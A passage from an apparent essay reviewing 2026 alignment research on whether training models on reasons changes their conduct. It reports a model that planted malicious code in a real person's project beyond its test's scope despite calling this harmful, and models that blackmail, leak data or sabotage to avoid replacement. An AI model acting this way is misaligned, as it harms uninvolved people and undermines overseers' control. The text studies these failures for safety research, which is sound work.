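The last of the five marks of grasp is acting on the reason one states. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later replayed the episode in simulation to compare the model's conduct with its judgment (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

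A model working on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the replay just before the attack and edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. From the same point, they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

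Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It said so more often as they added more evidence. But its attack rate didn't change, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model therefore attacked much less when explicitly told not to, but not when given only the facts that justified the prohibition.

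Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment. The size of the gap between what the models said and did also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

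All the replays involved hacking tasks in simulated settings, so they don't show how often models act against their stated judgment elsewhere. A direct question also draws attention to the harm, which the task does not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about real-world harm. The gap between judgment and action may therefore arise partly because models don't consider the harm and partly because they consider it and attack anyway. Making the model answer the question and then continue the same run would help to separate these causes. If it stopped attacking once it had written that a real person would suffer, the judgment could guide its conduct, but the model had not considered it before attacking.

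## What training on reasons changes

Examples of good conduct, just like preference comparisons, are consistent with many different reasons. If the assistant in a set of training conversations always declines to read out an employee's private messages, a model trained on those conversations might learn to protect people's privacy, to follow company policy, or to refuse whenever the word "messages" comes up.

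Developers can't demonstrate the right conduct for every situation a model will meet, but they can include the reasons for that conduct in the training data. In May 2026, two teams connected with Anthropic published tests of this approach. They kept the conduct in the examples the same or nearly the same, changed the reasons given for it, and looked at what the models did in unfamiliar situations.

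### Two reasons for one taste in cheese

Some developers write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how they want their models to behave. They usually teach it through example answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before the examples. In this stage, a pretrained model continues next-token training on machine-written documents about the spec and the reasons behind it. Researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training.

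Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie:

1. Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by a liking for things that are affordable and easy to get, the other by a liking for things associated with American culture.
2. They trained one copy of the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.
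4. They asked both copies about subjects other than cheese.

The copy trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since both copies were trained on the same conversations, the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents and given ordinary assistant training, but not trained on the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

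That last comparison matters because there is a duller explanation. Documents full of praise for American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. If the model has learned the value as the reason for its taste in cheese, the documents should have a larger effect when cheese training follows. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured this as

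extra effect = [*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only)] − [*T*(documents only) − *T*(neither)]

Here *T* is how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 40% to 50% without the cheese conversations, and from 42% to 65% with them. The extra effect is then 23 − 10, or 13 percentage points. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and got these results, where 0.10 would correspond to 10 points:

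| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Six of the twelve effects were clearly above zero and a seventh (Gemma on America) only just. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". Their version of the experiment was approximate, because some of the original data and scoring code was not public. They also trained each model once, whereas Li and colleagues trained it four times. But the clear original result evidently depends a good deal on the model and the value.

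### An assistant about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious conduct. In their test, a model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The training examples were single questions and answers, with no emails or tools.

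In the spec for this experiment, Li and colleagues explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI that knows only part of a situation shouldn't trust the argument that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two models misbehaved after different training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
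| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

This result has held up better than the one about cheese. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after both kinds of training. But Qwen3 was already at 14% after training on the examples alone, so the documents lowered its rate by only about three points.

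The gap can also close with more data. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of misconduct. But with the most examples, Qwen3 did about as well when trained only on examples with written reasoning, because the misconduct rate was close to zero with or without the documents.

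This catching up suggests that a model can also learn reasons from worked cases, though less efficiently than from general explanations. It isn't evidence that reasons are unnecessary, because the written reasoning in the examples states reasons too. The examples without written reasoning are the better comparison, and there the documents gave a large advantage. Models trained on the documents and then on answers alone did better than models trained on answers with reasoning but without the documents.

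The test also overlaps with the training documents, which discussed the temptation it involves, though the training examples contained nothing like an office full of emails. A model that had read millions of words about why an AI shouldn't cling to its existence may simply have had more relevant material to draw on.

### Bare rules, explained rules and subrules

People who write specs disagree about whether to explain their rules or add more of them. Explaining a rule might help a model work out what to do in a case nobody foresaw. More detailed rules would leave fewer such cases and less room for convenient interpretations. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by writing three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the length of the explained version.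 They trained models on the same amount of text for each spec.

Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, but they differed in how they affected the models' written reasoning. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes cited their own safety policies to justify a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
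|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse happens when a model fails to see what a rule is for. An assistant that leaks documents because it was instructed to protect the company follows some of its policy's wording but misses the purpose, much like someone who bars a guide dog from a restaurant to keep the diners happy. It makes sense that explaining the purpose would prevent this better than adding more wording.

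The subrules' success is harder to interpret. Detailed rules contain information about their purpose even if nobody states it, because a reader who sees twenty applications of a rule can often guess what they have in common. But the subrules may also have succeeded because they came closer to describing the test. To separate these two possibilities, researchers would need to test models on scenarios that none of the subrules covers. They could also write explanations that sound equally serious but have no connection with the rules they accompany. A model that learns from the content of explanations should do worse when trained on these.

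### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were already old when the study appeared. They chose these models partly because neither could have read about the tests in pretraining. The tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime, and Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

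Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on ten thousand similar scenarios in which an assistant turned down the opportunity, but this brought the rate down only to 15%. They then generated the answers again with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. The assistants in these new examples still refused, but they were more likely to discuss their values and obligations when they did.

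| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these examples | none | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row, the most striking, covers conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, the person in charge of a power grid's computer security asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. The existing limit dates from an accident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a number and says it would first want to know why that accident happened and whether anyone has since fixed the cause. It treats the limit as having a purpose and asks whether that purpose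 still applies.

Nothing in that conversation resembles a chance to commit blackmail, yet training on a small set of such conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about refusing similar temptations. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on scenarios close to the tests improved test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a good score after such training is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

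Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in models that had otherwise received only generic training. The stories could narrate a character's motives as well as its actions, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the motives mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

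### What else was different about the better answers

The reasoned answers may have been better in ways unrelated to reasons. Kutasov and colleagues rule out two such explanations fairly well. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, because the gap was similar when they cut several of the datasets to exactly 8,000 conversations. The assistant's choices don't explain it either, because the researchers had removed every conversation in which the assistant gave in to the temptation.

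They also rebuilt the advice data without some of the steps used to produce it. Misconduct barely changed, at 2%, when they left out the step that improved the users' questions. It rose to 19% when they left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. So the benefit came from something in the answers, but a rewrite can change the tone, the amount of caution and the advice itself along with the reasons, and this experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

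The instruction used to produce the best refusals described an assistant that cared about "operating transparently within established societal rules and norms" and was deeply opposed to departing from guidelines. A model trained on these refusals could have learned simply to respect whatever rules are in force, which would also prevent blackmail. One published sample fits this reading. The assistant declines to alter performance records, and among its considerations are its duty to stay within established rules and a warning that anyone who changes the records will lose their job. The sample from the ordinary refusals also gives reasons. The assistant rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The experiment therefore compared two sets of refusals that both contained reasoning, with the best ones containing more of it and a different kind.

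Some changes that involved no reasons also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, misconduct in the tests fell faster. Varied data seems to improve generalisation whether or not it includes reasons.

A simple control would test whether the content of the reasons matters or whether any ethical-sounding reason would do. Researchers could keep every refusal but swap the reasons among them, so that an assistant declines to falsify records because a colleague has a right to a fair hearing. If misconduct still fell to 3%, then learning to sound like someone who takes ethics seriously would have been enough.

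There is some evidence that the models learned a character as well as a set of reasons. Before this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. Kutasov and colleagues report that this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

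### When later training points the other way

A few bad examples shouldn't be enough to make a model act against a reason it has understood. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the most profitable crew. The charter gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and has a series of rules for breaking ties. They then trained all the models to do the job on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

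Two versions of a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, were tested on choices where the two motives conflicted. The one that had read about the charter chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result on a larger scale. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, though, the charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and said it preferred the charter to profit, about as readily as before.

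The 2% figure makes the result look more fragile than it was. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so they gave no information about which to follow. Every example that did distinguish between the motives contradicted the documents. A new clerk who had read the charter and then saw experienced colleagues ignore it whenever following it would have cost money might also conclude that nobody took it seriously.

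Baines and colleagues ran a stricter test in their own version of the experiment on the assistant about to be replaced, where the good examples did count against the bad ones. When 2% of the examples showed the assistant violating the spec, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents, compared with 65% in the one trained without them. The reasons protected both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 to some extent. Making 20% of the examples bad was enough to cancel that protection in Qwen2.5, returning misconduct to 67%, about its level before any alignment training. In Qwen3, the protection lasted until 80% of the examples were bad.

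Baines and colleagues also used documents to teach models a charter with seven clauses, then demonstrated only five of them in later examples. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing any clerk applying them. These results weaken the hope that descriptions can replace demonstrations. They are less informative about whether models learn reasons, because the documents mostly presented the charter as something to apply exactly, and a clerk couldn't work out some of its details, such as a tie going to the crew with the lower registry number, from an understanding of fairness.

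Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. With supervised examples, documents about the charter made one Gemma model 34 percentage points more likely to choose the charter's crew. With reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow the candidates, sometimes in the documents' exact words, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

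OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports earlier, disappointing results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including why those AIs rejected the alternative, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks, the two copies still differed on questions closely related to the documents. On more realistic tests the difference mostly disappeared, and in one test the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better.

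Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its training never required the model to apply what was in the documents. The OpenAI documents were also mostly invented scenarios rather than explanations of a spec.

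In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations that displayed the desired traits worked well, even in situations unlike the training data. Training on documents took weeks to get right, and the early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them. The model also learned one behaviour without its reason. The team tried to teach it to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, but it began asking about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each training example was sensible, but none showed a case where the reason for asking didn't apply.

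### Dispositions and deliberation

The philosopher Raphaël Millière would see these failures as typical. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), he argues that ordinary post-training gives a model separate dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless, but not the ability to decide between them when they conflict. A model that has learned to refuse a request about bombs will probably refuse one about missiles. But when a prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, the answer depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly.

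People have the same trouble when they are rushed or upset. Millière's claim is that they can usually also step back. An employee whose colleague urgently wants access to a protected system can ask what would happen if she refused, whether there is a safer way to help, and what the security rule is meant to prevent. Real deliberation of this kind, on Millière's account, requires at least four things:

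- noticing that norms conflict, even in an unfamiliar case;
- judging how relevant and how strong each norm is in the circumstances;
- settling the conflict by weighing these considerations on principle;
- acting on the result.

Millière argues that training a model to write out its reasoning isn't enough, because DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, could write down a safety concern and then do the harmful thing anyway.

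The experiments on reasons partly answer this. The blackmail test involves a conflict between norms, since the assistant has instructions to pursue a goal and can do so only by harming someone. Advice on dilemmas gives a model practice in weighing such conflicts, and this practice evidently affected what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. That is more than a disposition to refuse a certain kind of request, though a strong general respect for rules could produce the same score.

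Models are still weakest at acting on their own judgments. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5's training therefore probably included them, yet in the UK AI Security Institute's replays the model still attacked in circumstances where, when asked, it called the attack harmful. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than a new experimental result, but it comes from people with unusually good access to the models. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing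 out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check why it acts as it does.

### Adopting a reason and assessing it

The models in the cheese experiment adopted whichever reason they read about, and it guided how they generalised, so they had learned more than a list of preferences. But a learner that assesses reasons sometimes rejects one, and neither model had grounds to do so, because both explanations fitted the preferences and liking cheap things is no more mistaken than liking American ones. The clerks in the invented world also adopted fairness or profit depending on what they had read.

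A model could therefore absorb prevailing justifications the same way it absorbs prevailing norms, as talkie did with its writers' defence of the norm against interracial marriage. Training on reasons would then make a model more consistent, including in its mistakes, because it would apply both good and bad reasons to new cases.

But people also get most of their reasons from others, and they can still use them independently, as the Germantown settlers did with the golden rule.

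People can also check some of the reasons they hear. A child who is told "that hurts her" knows what being hit feels like and can see the other girl cry. A language model can't check reasons this way, but it could compare them with the medicine, economics and history in its training text, some of which bears on whether a justification is true. A model that used this knowledge to challenge a popular but false justification would be doing something close to assessing it, even though both the justification and the knowledge came from other people.

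Developers may want a model to follow rules it disagrees with. The instruction that Kutasov and colleagues used for their best refusals told the assistant to object openly to a rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. A model trained this way might recognize that a rule has lost its justification and still follow it. Researchers would therefore have to ask the model for its judgment of the rule, separately from observing whether it follows the rule.

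None of these experiments sets a common bad reason against a rare good one. Researchers could do this with the village well. They could train a model on documents about a ban on drinking from it, nine tenths of which mention the ghost and one tenth the arsenic, and then on examples in which people keep to the ban. They could then tell the model that the village has installed a filter that removes the arsenic, and ask whether the ban still makes sense. A model that follows the most common reason would keep the ban, since the filter does nothing about the ghost, while one that assesses the reasons would drop it. If the answer changed only when the researchers made arsenic the more common explanation in the documents, the model would be relying on how often each reason appears, much as another model might rely on how often each verdict appears.
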